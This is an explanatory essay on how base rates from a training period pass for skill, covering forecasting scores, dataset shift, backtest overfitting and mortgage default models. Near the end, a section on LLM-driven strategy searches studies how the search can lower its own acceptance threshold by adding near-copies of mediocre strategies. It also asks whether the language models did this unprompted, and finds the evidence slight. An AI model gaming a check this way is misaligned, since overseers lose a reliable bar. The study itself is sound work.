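# How the base rates of a training period pass for skill in models trained on outcomes

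## What outcome-trained models learn, and how skill is measured

An outcome-trained model is one that developers fit or reward based on how past cases turned out. Lenders build such models from loans that borrowers repaid or failed to repay, hospitals from the records of patients who did or did not fall ill, and AI companies from questions about world events that have since resolved yes or no. The output is usually a probability for each new case, which combines the base rate, meaning the share of cases in a group or period in which the event happens, with whatever sets that case apart. While conditions stay as they were in the training data, both improve the forecasts, and the usual measures of performance do not separate them. A regime is a period in which base rates and the relations between inputs and outcomes stay roughly stable. A model that scores well mostly because of the base rates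 of one regime may no longer score well in the next.

Weather forecasting had this problem as early as 1884, when Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the country. Only 100 of them predicted a tornado, and tornadoes occurred in just 51 of the 2,803 cases. Finley claimed an accuracy of 95.6 to 98.6%, according to *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a history by the US National Weather Service. His forecasts were right 96.6% of the time overall, but someone who knew only that tornadoes are rare could have forecast "no tornado" every time and been right 98.2% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that critics responded within six months. Finley's forecasts did have some skill, though the percentage correct did not show it. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, puts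 their improvement over random chance at 36%.

### Base rate plus evidence

Bayes' theorem gives the exact way in which the two kinds of knowledge combine. It is simplest in odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

log-odds of the event for this case = log-odds of the base rate + log of the evidence ratio

The evidence ratio is how many times more common a case's features are when the event happens than when it does not. The statistician I. J. Good called its logarithm the weight of evidence, and *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes this weight as an adjustment to the log-odds that held before anyone looked at the case.

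In an invented clinic, 10% of patients have some illness. A warning sign appears in 40% of the ill patients and 6.7% of the others, so the evidence ratio for a patient with the sign is 6. The odds start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. (In natural logarithms, this is −2.20 + 1.79 = −0.41.) The same method gives 6.7% for a patient without the sign. If the illness spreads to 30% of patients, the sign is as informative as before, but the odds start at 3 to 7. A patient with the sign now has a 72% probability of being ill, but a model trained in the earlier period still outputs 40%.

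A model trained on outcomes learns the base rate of its training period because that rate was correct for the training data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker point out in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that if training a classifier reaches the minimum of squared error or a logarithmic loss, its output probabilities depend on the base rates of the training set. Logistic regression adds a constant to a weighted sum of the inputs to get the log-odds, and at the best fit its average forecast on the training data equals the training base rate exactly. Each forecast is a single number that doesn't show how much of it came from the base rate and how much from the evidence.

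A scoring rule is proper if, on average, the true probability gets the best score. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) treats this as a minimum requirement for any useful rule. Training on an improper rule would converge on the wrong values. The true probability for a case in the training period includes that period's base rate, so a proper rule rewards a model for getting the base rate right as well as for telling cases apart.

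### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is out of the forecaster's hands, and the second is the price of being wrong about the probability.

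With a base rate of 10%, a forecaster who says 10% for every case has a squared error of 0.81 when the event happens and 0.01 when it doesn't, for an average score of 0.09. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The improvement from 0.25 to 0.09 looks like considerable skill, but the forecaster only needed to know the base rate. If the rate then rises to 30%, a forecaster who still says 10% scores 0.21 + (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

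Allan Murphy, the same meteorologist who later wrote up the Finley case, split the Brier score in 1973 into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Computing them starts with grouping the cases by the forecast they received. Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the share of events among the cases that received it. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster and, despite the name, higher values are worse. Resolution is the average squared gap between those same shares and the overall base rate. It measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases in which the event happens. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate of the sample. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* shows that each part is also a difference between scores, which makes the parts easier to interpret.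 Reliability is how much recalibrating would improve the forecaster's score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts would score than the base rate, and uncertainty is the score from forecasting the base rate in every case.

In the first period, the forecaster who always says 10% has a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.09. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, useless for guiding decisions about individual patients. After the base rate rises to 30%, uncertainty is 0.21 and reliability is 0.04. Here reliability is the squared gap between the average forecast and the base rate, which Merkle and Hartman (2018) call miscalibration-in-the-large in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. Because the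 gap is squared, an average forecast that is ten percentage points off adds only 0.01 to the Brier score, which is easy to overlook in a running total.

The clinic model, which forecasts 40% or 6.7%, scores 0.080 in the first period, with a resolution of 0.010. It beats the coin by 0.17, of which 0.16 comes from the base rate and 0.01 from using the sign.

### Skill depends on the reference

Forecasters deal with this by measuring skill as improvement over a stated reference forecast. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the reference's score, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no improvement. The clinic's model has a skill of 0.68 measured against always predicting 50%, but 0.11 measured against the base rate. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees 0.68 without its reference will greatly overestimate what the model can do.

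Even the base rate of the whole sample can be too weak a reference. Siegert argues that where the observations show trends, seasons or persistence, the reference should use them too, and illustrates this with forecasts of European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009. The example uses the continuous ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score for quantities measured on a scale. The forecasts scored 0.138 degrees, against 0.22 for the long-run distribution of temperatures and 0.18 for a simple rule that started from the previous summer's temperature. With that rule as the reference, the resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043, so nearly half of the apparent resolution could be had from the previous summer's temperature alone.

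In markets, the natural baseline for measuring skill is the price. About 73% of the outcomes on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events, resolve to No. In Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*, the maker of a program that always buys No concedes that it has to pay less than $0.73 per contract to make money in the long run. If it paid $0.75 for contracts that pay $1 when they win, it would be right about 73% of the time and still lose about two cents per contract.

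Skill scores can be biased in small samples. Wheatcroft considers two forecasters whose errors are equally large on average, so the skill of one over the other should be zero. But with N forecasts, the expected skill score based on squared error is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.11 for 20 forecasts and −0.01 for 200.

### When pooling produces skill from nothing

A more serious problem arises when a sample mixes groups with different base rates. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two islands where weather forecasting is impossible. Temperatures varied at random around a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Each day's forecast of whether the temperature would be above zero consisted of 100 random draws from the island's own climate, unrelated to that day's weather. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days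 per island for each value of α. No forecast was better than the local base rate, so the skill should have been zero throughout. But when they pooled the islands and computed the scores in the conventional way, the reported skill was positive, and it grew as the difference between the two climates increased.

The reason is that the reference forecast uses the islands' pooled base rate of 50%, which scores 0.25. With α at 1, the event happens on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. The random draws reproduce those two rates and score about 0.13, so their reported skill is about 0.46. That skill requires knowing only which island a forecast is for. In the split, the variance between the groups' base rates counts as resolution.

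Changing the score does not help much. Hamill and Juras found that the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure of how well forecasts rank cases, was inflated too, even though it gives 0.5 to any constant forecast and so seems immune to base rates. It was inflated because days on the warm island have both higher forecasts and more events.

Pooling also shifts weight towards the places where the event is less predictable from its base rate. In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras take two sites with local rain probabilities of 5% and 25%, a forecast of 5% for both, and a dry day. Skill is 0 at the first site and 0.96 at the second. Pooling them gives 0.92, whereas the average of the two scores is 0.48. The effect is also large in real data. For 25 winters of US rainfall forecasts, a standard score for yes-or-no forecasts was 0.415 when Hamill and Juras put all locations in one table,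 and about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often it rains there and averaged the groups' scores.

Hamill and Juras accept that one can calculate skill with the pooled score, which uses a different reference, but they advise against it. They argue that the varying climate is a hidden variable that belongs among the predictors, and that the extra credit makes a good model and a mediocre one look alike. They seem right if the aim is to learn whether a model can forecast the weather. They suggest scoring each group separately before averaging, or redefining the event so that it is equally frequent everywhere, for instance "warmer than the local median". They also advise checking that a pure base-rate forecast scores zero. The drawback is that the samples are smaller, which makes base rates hard to estimate.

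Suppose that half the questions in a forecasting test concern a topic where 5% resolve yes, and half concern a topic where 45% do. The pooled base rate is 25%. A forecaster who knows the two topics' rates but nothing about any single question has a skill of 0.21 relative to that pooled rate. This matters for language models trained on resolved questions. When the topics are very mixed, even the reference rate becomes arbitrary. Merkle and Hartman discuss a four-year US government tournament whose questions ranged from stock indices to disease counts. The base rate of "the first listed answer" had no particular meaning there and changed with the order of the answers. The arithmetic in the two-topic example is the same for two periods, one calm and one turbulent. Any input that reveals the period, such as the level of interest rates, will then raise a model's pooled score, and the gain will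 look like an ability to tell individual cases apart.

### Three ways for conditions to change

How well such a model performs later depends on what changes in the data. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed standard terms for these changes because existing definitions conflicted, in one instance within a single paper.

In prior shift, also called label shift, the base rate changes while cases of each outcome keep looking the same. For example, more patients are ill, but ill patients show a given sign as often as before. Moreno-Torres and colleagues associate prior shift with problems in which the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but the probability of the event for each kind of case does not. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes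 changes, and the strict definition also requires the mix of inputs to stay the same.

The clinic example shows why the distinction matters. In the last three rows below, the share of ill patients has risen from 10% to 30%, but the model still gives its old forecasts of 40% and 6.7%.

| Situation | Patients with the sign | Ill, with sign / without | Model's Brier score | Score of the current base rate |
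|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 10% | 40% / 6.7% | 0.080 | 0.09 |
| Change in the inputs alone | 70% | 40% / 6.7% | 0.187 | 0.21 |
| Prior shift | 16.7% | 72% / 21.6% | 0.210 | 0.21 |
| Concept drift (the sign loses its meaning) | 10% | 30% / 30% | 0.260 | 0.21 |

If the clinic receives more patients with the sign, the model remains perfectly calibrated and keeps its skill of 0.11, although its raw score more than doubles. Under prior shift, the model loses its skill but still ranks patients as well as before. Every patient's log-odds shift by the same amount, 1.35, so one correction to the base rate would lower the score to 0.175. Under concept drift, no correction could recover the skill in this example, because the evidence ratio is now 1.

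A model is calibrated only for a particular population. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the example of a classifier of lung X-rays during a pandemic, whose old probabilities no longer fit when the prevalence of the virus changes. Real shifts are also seldom as pure as those in the table. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought mixed shifts were rare and considered them impossible to solve. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes criticism that assuming a pure shift is insufficient for common tasks, and studies shifts in which the base rate and the inputs change one after the other.

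### Luck, leakage and regularities that expire

A good past score can have other sources than lasting skill, and the cases in later sections involve at least three.

Luck through selection arises when someone tries many models and keeps the best. If 1,000 people answer 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, we should expect one or two of them to get at least 17 right. Their scores are real but have no predictive value, and on the next 20 questions they will average 10 correct answers.

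Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model during a test. It is a particular danger in backtests, which test a model on past data as if it had been used at the time. The information can come from a revised economic figure, a misdated news article, or a language model's memory of what happened, and the score then partly measures recall rather than forecasting skill.

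The last source is a real regularity that holds only for its period. The event did happen in 10% of cases, or the sign did mean what the model learned it meant, and the pattern will show up again in any fresh sample from the same period. This makes it harder to catch than the other two sources. Fresh cases expose a lucky pick, and forecasts made before the event expose leakage, even if conditions never change, but a regularity of the period passes both tests until the period ends. Projecting a correlation to other times and places requires background knowledge that a score from within the period cannot supply. Corfield's *Projection and Projectability* connects this difficulty to the philosophical problem of induction, and in particular to the question of what background knowledge justifies such a projection.

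Knowing base rates improves a model's forecasts, just as knowing how common an illness is improves a doctor's diagnoses. Relying on them is a mistake only when someone assumes they will last. In seasonal climate forecasting, Barnston (2010) found that temperature forecasts generally had more skill than rainfall forecasts, partly because the forecasters had recognized a changing base rate and correctly raised the probability of above-normal temperatures to reflect the warming trend. The forecasts still gave above-normal temperatures too little probability, and Barnston suggested improving the climate models behind them by letting greenhouse gas concentrations vary over time.

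## Trading strategies chosen by backtest

A trading strategy is a set of rules for when to buy, when to sell and how much. Most investors won't wait years to learn whether the rules work, so they test them on past prices, which is called a backtest. A researcher can backtest thousands of versions of a strategy and keep the best. That version is a model trained on outcomes, because the researcher chose it for its results on past prices. Its good record may come more from luck or the conditions of that period than from lasting skill, and the standard statistical tests address only luck.

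Most backtests use the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. If returns are independent and normally distributed, and the true ratio is near zero, an estimate from y years of data has a standard error of about 1/√y, which is 0.45 for five years. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019) calculate in *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* that it takes 43 years of data to be 99.9% confident that a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 differs from noise. Most backtests cover no more than two decades, and 43 years would probably span several market regimes.

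### A good backtest from nothing

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, as a random walk, in which past prices don't help predict the next move. They searched for the best monthly trading rule by varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations bought on the 11th business day of the month and held for four days. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.27. A significance test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% probability that the true ratio was below zero, although no rule could have had any skill on these prices.

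Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, ran a similar search on the first 400 days of an 800-day random walk, then tested the winning rule on the rest. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.62 in the first half and −1.02 in the second, and averaged close to zero on 2,000 new random walks. Prices in the first half had happened to rise on certain days of the month, and the search had found the rule that bought just before those days.

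A researcher can get a similar result without discarding any candidates. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, assigned random numbers to US stocks and used them as buy or sell signals. He reversed any signal that lost money in the backtest, so that every signal made money, then combined several. He judged the results by the t-statistic, which is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. By convention, a value above about 2 counts as significant. Combining five random signals, each with a t-statistic of 1, produced a strategy with an average t-statistic above 2. Choosing which signals to combine makes the bias much worse. Picking the best k of n signals inflates the result almost as much as picking the best of nᵏ, so combining the best 3 of 20 is nearly as bad as picking the best of 8,000.

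### How good the best of N should look

Suppose that a researcher tries N independent strategies, all with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over one year of data, each measured ratio is approximately a random draw from the standard normal distribution. Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the expected value of the largest draw:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. Ten worthless strategies give an expected best ratio of 1.57 after one year. For a backtest of y years, the expected best ratio is the one-year figure divided by √y, because longer records are less noisy.

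With 45 strategies, the two values of Z⁻¹ are 2.01 and 2.40, and the formula gives 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40 = 2.24. For five years of data, we divide this by the square root of five, which is also 2.24. The best of 45 worthless strategies should therefore show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.

Solving for y gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years needed to keep the expected best ratio among worthless strategies down to a chosen level:

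minimum length in years ≈ (E[max] / chosen ratio)²

For a chosen ratio of 1, seven trials require about two years, 45 require five, 1,000 require between ten and eleven, and a million require about 24. The requirement grows slowly because the largest of many normal draws increases slowly with the number of draws. A simpler upper bound for N trials is 2 ln N divided by the square of the chosen ratio, but it is loose, giving 7.6 years for 45 trials. Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient for avoiding overfitting.

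The formula also assumes that trials are independent. For 8,800 independent trials on four years of data, it gives an expected best ratio of about 1.9, but the search on the random walk found a best ratio of 1.27, which is what the formula gives for about 100 trials. Many of the 8,800 rules hold almost the same positions on almost the same days, so counting each as a separate trial overstates the best ratio expected by chance.

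If a strategy's later returns don't depend on its earlier ones, the winner of such a search should earn nothing afterwards, on average. It can lose money if its cumulative profits tend to return to a long-run level. When Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies of this kind, those with the best backtests had the worst later results, because losses followed their lucky gains. They list economic cycles, bursting bubbles and overcrowded trades among the causes of such reversals in real markets.

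These corrections are possible only if researchers say how many strategies they tried, and Bailey and colleagues complain that almost nobody does. They compare the omission to an old fraud. A manager emails a market forecast to a large list of people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall, then does the same with only those who got the correct forecast. If the list starts with 102,400 names, 100 people will have received ten correct forecasts in a row after ten rounds.

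### The probability of backtest overfitting

One common safeguard is to hold back part of the data for a final check, but this takes no account of how many strategies the researcher tried, and the researcher often knows how markets moved in that part anyway. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, proposed a procedure that uses every part of the history both to choose strategies and to test them:

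1. Put the profits and losses of all N strategies in a table, with a column for each strategy and a row for each day.
2. Cut the table by date into an even number of equal blocks. The paper recommends 16 for most uses.
3. Take half of the blocks for training and leave the other half for testing. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the training half, and rank it against the others in the testing half.
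5. Count the splits in which the winner from the training half falls below the median in the testing half. Their share of all splits is the probability of backtest overfitting.

If past performance doesn't predict which strategy is better, the winner should land below the median about half the time. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting strategies when this probability of overfitting exceeds 5%. For the monthly rules on the random walk, it was 55%. They then built a second price series with a real monthly effect by raising returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule there had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 on the random walk, but the probability of overfitting was only 13%.

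The procedure evaluates a way of choosing among strategies, so its result depends on the list of candidates. If a researcher leaves out failed trials, the estimated probability of overfitting is too low. Adding strategies that were bound to fail also lowers the estimate, because they make the favorite look better by comparison. A group of equally good strategies can get a high estimate only because their ranking changes at random from one half of the data to the other.

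Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, raise two further objections. Many splits train on later blocks and test on earlier ones, so the procedure does not fully preserve chronological order. The 12,870 splits also share most of their data, so they contain far less information than the same number of separate tests would. Both objections are sound, though the second mainly concerns how precise the estimate is.

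### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct the winner's ratio directly, for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The calculation starts with the ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce:

SR₀ = √V × E[max]

V is the variance of the measured Sharpe ratios across all the trials, and E[max] is the expected maximum from the formula above. The deflated ratio is then a probability:

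DSR = Z( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4) )

Z is the cumulative normal distribution, T is the number of returns, and SR and SR₀ are ratios per period, for example per day. The skewness g₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis g₄ is high when extreme returns are common. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Negative skewness and high kurtosis make the estimated ratio less certain, so they lower the result when the ratio is above the luck threshold.

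Suppose that the best of 45 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 on five years of daily data, and that the 45 ratios vary about as much as they would from noise alone. If this were the only strategy tried, the probability that its true ratio is above zero would be 99.96%. Against the luck threshold of 1, its deflated ratio is 0.87, or 0.83 if the returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30. Either way, the strategy falls short of 0.95, a common pass mark.

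It is less clear how well passing these tests predicts results in real markets. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, describe a score that a trading platform gives to its users' strategies. The score combines the deflated ratio, the probability of overfitting and three other checks. In simulated markets, it ranked a strategy with a real edge above one without it 98.9% of the time, and the deflated ratio alone did so 98.8% of the time. But in a preregistered test on new market data, the correlation between the score and later results was 0.013, indistinguishable from zero. Santoni and colleagues note that few of the strategies in that test had any edge left to detect, so the low correlation may be due as much to the strategies as to the score.

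### What happened after the backtest

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 trading strategies. Users had developed them on the website of Quantopian, a company that let the public write and test trading algorithms. Each strategy had at least six months of market data from after its development. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variance in later performance, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.16. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later Sharpe ratio fell below the one in the backtest, as expected if repeated testing selects for luck.

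The 2.5% figure partly reflects the noise in six months of results. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over half a year is about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, even those true ratios would explain only about 11% of the variance in six-month results. The backtests explained much less than that, but a good part of the unexplained variance would have been there even without overfitting. The relation between the number of backtests and the shortfall is better evidence of overfitting.

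Wiecki and colleagues also trained a machine learning model on many features of the backtests, including volatility and the frequency of extreme returns. It explained 17% of the variance in later performance among strategies held out of its training. A portfolio of strategies it selected had a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. In a passage reprinted in Quantpedia's *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*, the researchers warn that the model may have learned which type of strategy did well in the months when most of the strategies were tested. Holding out some strategies does not guard against this, because they were trading in the same months.

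McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of stock returns, and found that performance fell by 58% after publication. They suggested that either investors read the papers and traded the profits away, or part of the original result was luck. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 published strategies using US stock data from 1963 to 2014. They dropped 12 whose original results they could not reproduce well, and found that the Sharpe ratios of the rest fell by 43% on average after publication.

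To separate the two explanations, Falck and colleagues looked for features that predicted which strategies would decay most. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation, with each later year adding about five percentage points to the decline. That fits both explanations, since researchers have tried more strategies over the years and investors may have become quicker to copy them. Signs of overfitting, such as complicated formulas and results that depended on a few observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily investors could trade on a strategy added almost nothing. The evidence therefore favors overfitting, although the effect of publication year could include a large effect of copying.

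Rej and colleagues reach a similar discount by modeling how researchers behave. In their model, a researcher has a strategy that really works, but its backtest falls short of what the investment committee requires. The researcher adjusts the strategy until the backtest passes, and each adjustment improves the backtest but makes the strategy slightly worse. For true Sharpe ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 and a required ratio of about 0.7, the backtest overstates later performance by a factor of about two.

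A third reason a strategy might decay is that the conditions it depended on ended, whether or not anyone copied it or found it by luck. The average decline after publication is not enough to tell this reason from the other two.

### Right about the period

The winner of Quantopian's first trading contest described such a case in the forum discussion of Wiecki and colleagues' paper. The contest required a good backtest, so the winner searched the web for stocks that had performed well during the backtest period and wrote an algorithm that bought them. This leakage made the backtest worthless as evidence. But the algorithm also did very well during the month of the contest, on prices that nobody had seen when it was written, because it could only bet on rising prices and prices rose that month. It did badly once the overall market declined.

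A strategy that has found a real pattern in its period should pass the tests for luck. Economists call an extreme version of this the peso problem. From 1954 to 1976, Mexico kept its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar. In the early 1970s, Mexican deposits paid more interest than American ones, which would have looked like free money to anyone who compared the returns. The higher interest made sense if investors thought a devaluation was possible. The devaluation came in August 1976, and the peso lost more than a third of its value. Data that ended in July 1976 included the extra interest investors earned for bearing this risk, but not the loss.

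Selling insurance against market crashes can look profitable in a backtest only because the test period had no crash. Suppose the strategy earns an average of $1 in a month without a crash, with a standard deviation of $1.50, and loses $99 in a month with one. If the chance of a crash is 1% each month, the expected profit is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $99 = 0. There is still a 55% chance that five years will pass without a crash, and a 30% chance that ten years will. A backtest on five years without a crash would show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.3.

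This backtest passes every test described so far. Its Sharpe ratio is more than twice the ratio expected from the best of 45 worthless strategies on five years of data. Even if the researcher picked it from 45 candidates, its deflated Sharpe ratio is above 0.99. The formula penalizes skewness and extreme returns, but it can only use the returns in the sample, and the return that would have made them skewed is missing.

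The estimated probability of overfitting can be close to zero even when the backtest selects the strategy that will lose the most in a crash. Suppose the researcher tries several versions of a strategy that differ only in how much insurance they sell, and ranks them by profit. In a calm history, the version that sells the most ranks first in practically every training half and every testing half. If the history contains a single crash, every split has one calm half, in which that version ranks first, and one half with the crash, in which it ranks last. Whichever half is used for training, its winner does worst in the other, and the estimated probability of overfitting rises to nearly 100%.

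Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure accounts for a structural break only if the break is in the data, and that if the whole dataset comes from one regime, a strategy may be overfit to that regime without the test showing it. Santoni and colleagues include a check on whether the evidence for a strategy comes mostly from one market regime. This check is useful when the history contains several regimes, but it cannot show how the strategy would do in a regime that has not yet occurred.

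In the example, a missing crash is a kind of luck, since the probability of a crash never changes. But it differs from the luck of picking the best of many strategies, because everyone who sells crash insurance in those years is lucky at the same time. Adjusting for the number of strategies tried does not correct for it, and neither does comparing the strategies with one another. A backtest on the calm years alone also looks the same whether crashes always had a 1% chance of happening or were impossible until conditions changed.

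In forecasting terms, the strategy has learned a base rate of zero for crashes. Over the five calm years, a forecaster who gave crashes a 0% chance each month would get a perfect Brier score of 0, while one who gave the correct 1% would score slightly worse, at 0.0001.

Selling insurance can still be a sensible business. If a crash cost the strategy $60 rather than $99, it would earn an average of $0.39 a month in the long run, as payment for taking a risk that others want to avoid. A backtest over a period without a crash would show $1 a month, about 2.5 times the long-run average. The first crash could ruin someone who relied on that figure to decide how much to borrow, even though the strategy is profitable.

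### Searches that correct themselves

Language models can now propose a strategy, test it and revise it, so each trial takes even less effort. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied the effect of building the correction for luck into such a search. The language model, which does not trade, proposes a candidate strategy, the system backtests it, and another step gives the model feedback for its next proposal. In the corrected version, the system accepts a candidate only if its Sharpe ratio exceeds the luck threshold √V × E[max], which is recalculated after every trial.

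Gençay ran 53 searches with two models, most of them with a budget of 100 candidates. In the main experiment, the searches looked for strategies in US stock data from 2017 to 2021 and evaluated them on data from 2022 to 2025. All 16 searches without the correction reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it reported finding nothing they could certify. The corrected searches seem to have been right to decline, since no selected strategy in any version had a later Sharpe ratio clearly different from zero. But the margin of error on the later ratios was typically about 0.9 either way, so a modest edge would have gone unnoticed. Gençay also did not plant a strategy that really worked, so the experiments don't show how often the correction would reject a good one.

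The 100 candidates in a typical search amounted to only six to eight independent streams of returns, because the models mostly generated variations on the same ideas. When Gençay ended corrected searches early, once the threshold had stayed above the best result for three trials in a row, they stopped after eight or nine trials with the same conclusion.

Putting the threshold inside the search creates a new problem, because the search can lower it. The threshold depends on how many trials there have been and on how much their results vary. A mediocre candidate raises the count but reduces the variation, and the second effect is larger. For a candidate whose result equals the average of the previous N, Gençay derives the approximate change:

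change in log threshold ≈ −(1/2N) × (1 − 1/ln N)

After 30 trials, one such candidate lowers the threshold by about 1.2%. A researcher could add near-copies of mediocre strategies until the threshold was low enough for a favored strategy to pass. This resembles the trick of padding a comparison with strategies that are bound to fail.

Gençay confirmed the effect by inserting 30 scripted near-copies into 12 recorded searches, which lowered the threshold by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. Setting a minimum for the variance reduced the median fall to 0.05, and never allowing the threshold to go down prevented it. The evidence that the language models learned to lower the threshold this way without scripting is slight. The median share of near-copies was 69% when the feedback included the threshold and 65% when it did not. Each figure comes from three searches, and the difference nearly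 disappeared when Gençay used a stricter or looser definition of a near-copy. With a threshold that could not fall, the share was 64%.

Even a threshold that cannot be manipulated depends only on the number of trials and the spread of their results, so it does not account for a crash missing from the data. An automated search for the highest Sharpe ratio in a calm period would tend to favor strategies that sell insurance against crashes, since those look best while no crash occurs, and they could pass the threshold.

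## Loan default models in US mortgages and online lending

Lenders use default models to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, and investors use them to value pools of loans. The standard model is a logistic regression fitted on past loans, with inputs such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Defaults also depend on factors that aren't in the loan application, such as future house prices and how carefully lenders screen borrowers. If these factors hardly vary during the training period, the model cannot learn their effect.

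### A model fitted before lenders sold most of their loans

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with troubled credit histories. Many US lenders sold these loans to investors through securitization, which turns a large pool of loans into tradable bonds. Lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, and about 70% from 2001 onwards.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, had data on 2.9 million securitized subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006. They fitted a logistic regression to the loans from 1997 to 2000 to predict default within two years. Its inputs included credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type, and whether the borrower had fully documented their income and assets. Without refitting it, they then compared its forecasts with the outcomes of later loans.

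| Year of loan | Average forecast | Actual defaults | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Between 2001 and 2004, the model's average default forecast fell by half, partly because the average credit score rose from 611 to 639, but actual defaults fell only slightly. National house prices did not fall in the two years after these loans were made, so falling prices cannot explain the gap. Defaults then rose sharply, and the model missed about three quarters of the defaults on loans made in 2006.

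The shortfall was largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. Among loans from 2006, a credit score 70 points lower added about 8 percentage points to the shortfall. Rajan and colleagues also fitted separate models for borrowers with complete and incomplete documents, and updated them each year. For 2006 loans, the shortfall was 20.1 percentage points among borrowers with incomplete documents and 9.8 among the rest. The two groups showed no significant difference for loans from 2001 and 2002.

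Rajan and colleagues say this pattern arose because lenders had stopped collecting "soft information," such as whether an applicant's job was secure or the appraisal of the house was inflated. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to find this out. The information never entered the data, but it affected who received a loan. Investors could not verify it, so they paid the same for any two loans with the same recorded features, and a lender that planned to sell a loan gained little by collecting it.

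Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score, and 20 of them would default. If the lender interviews them all and rejects 10 of those 20, then 10 of the remaining 90 default, or 11%. A model trained on these loans predicts 11% for that score, which is correct for applicants who have passed an interview. If the lender later stops interviewing, 20% default, but the model still predicts 11% because the recorded data look the same. This is called concept drift, because the same inputs now carry a higher risk.

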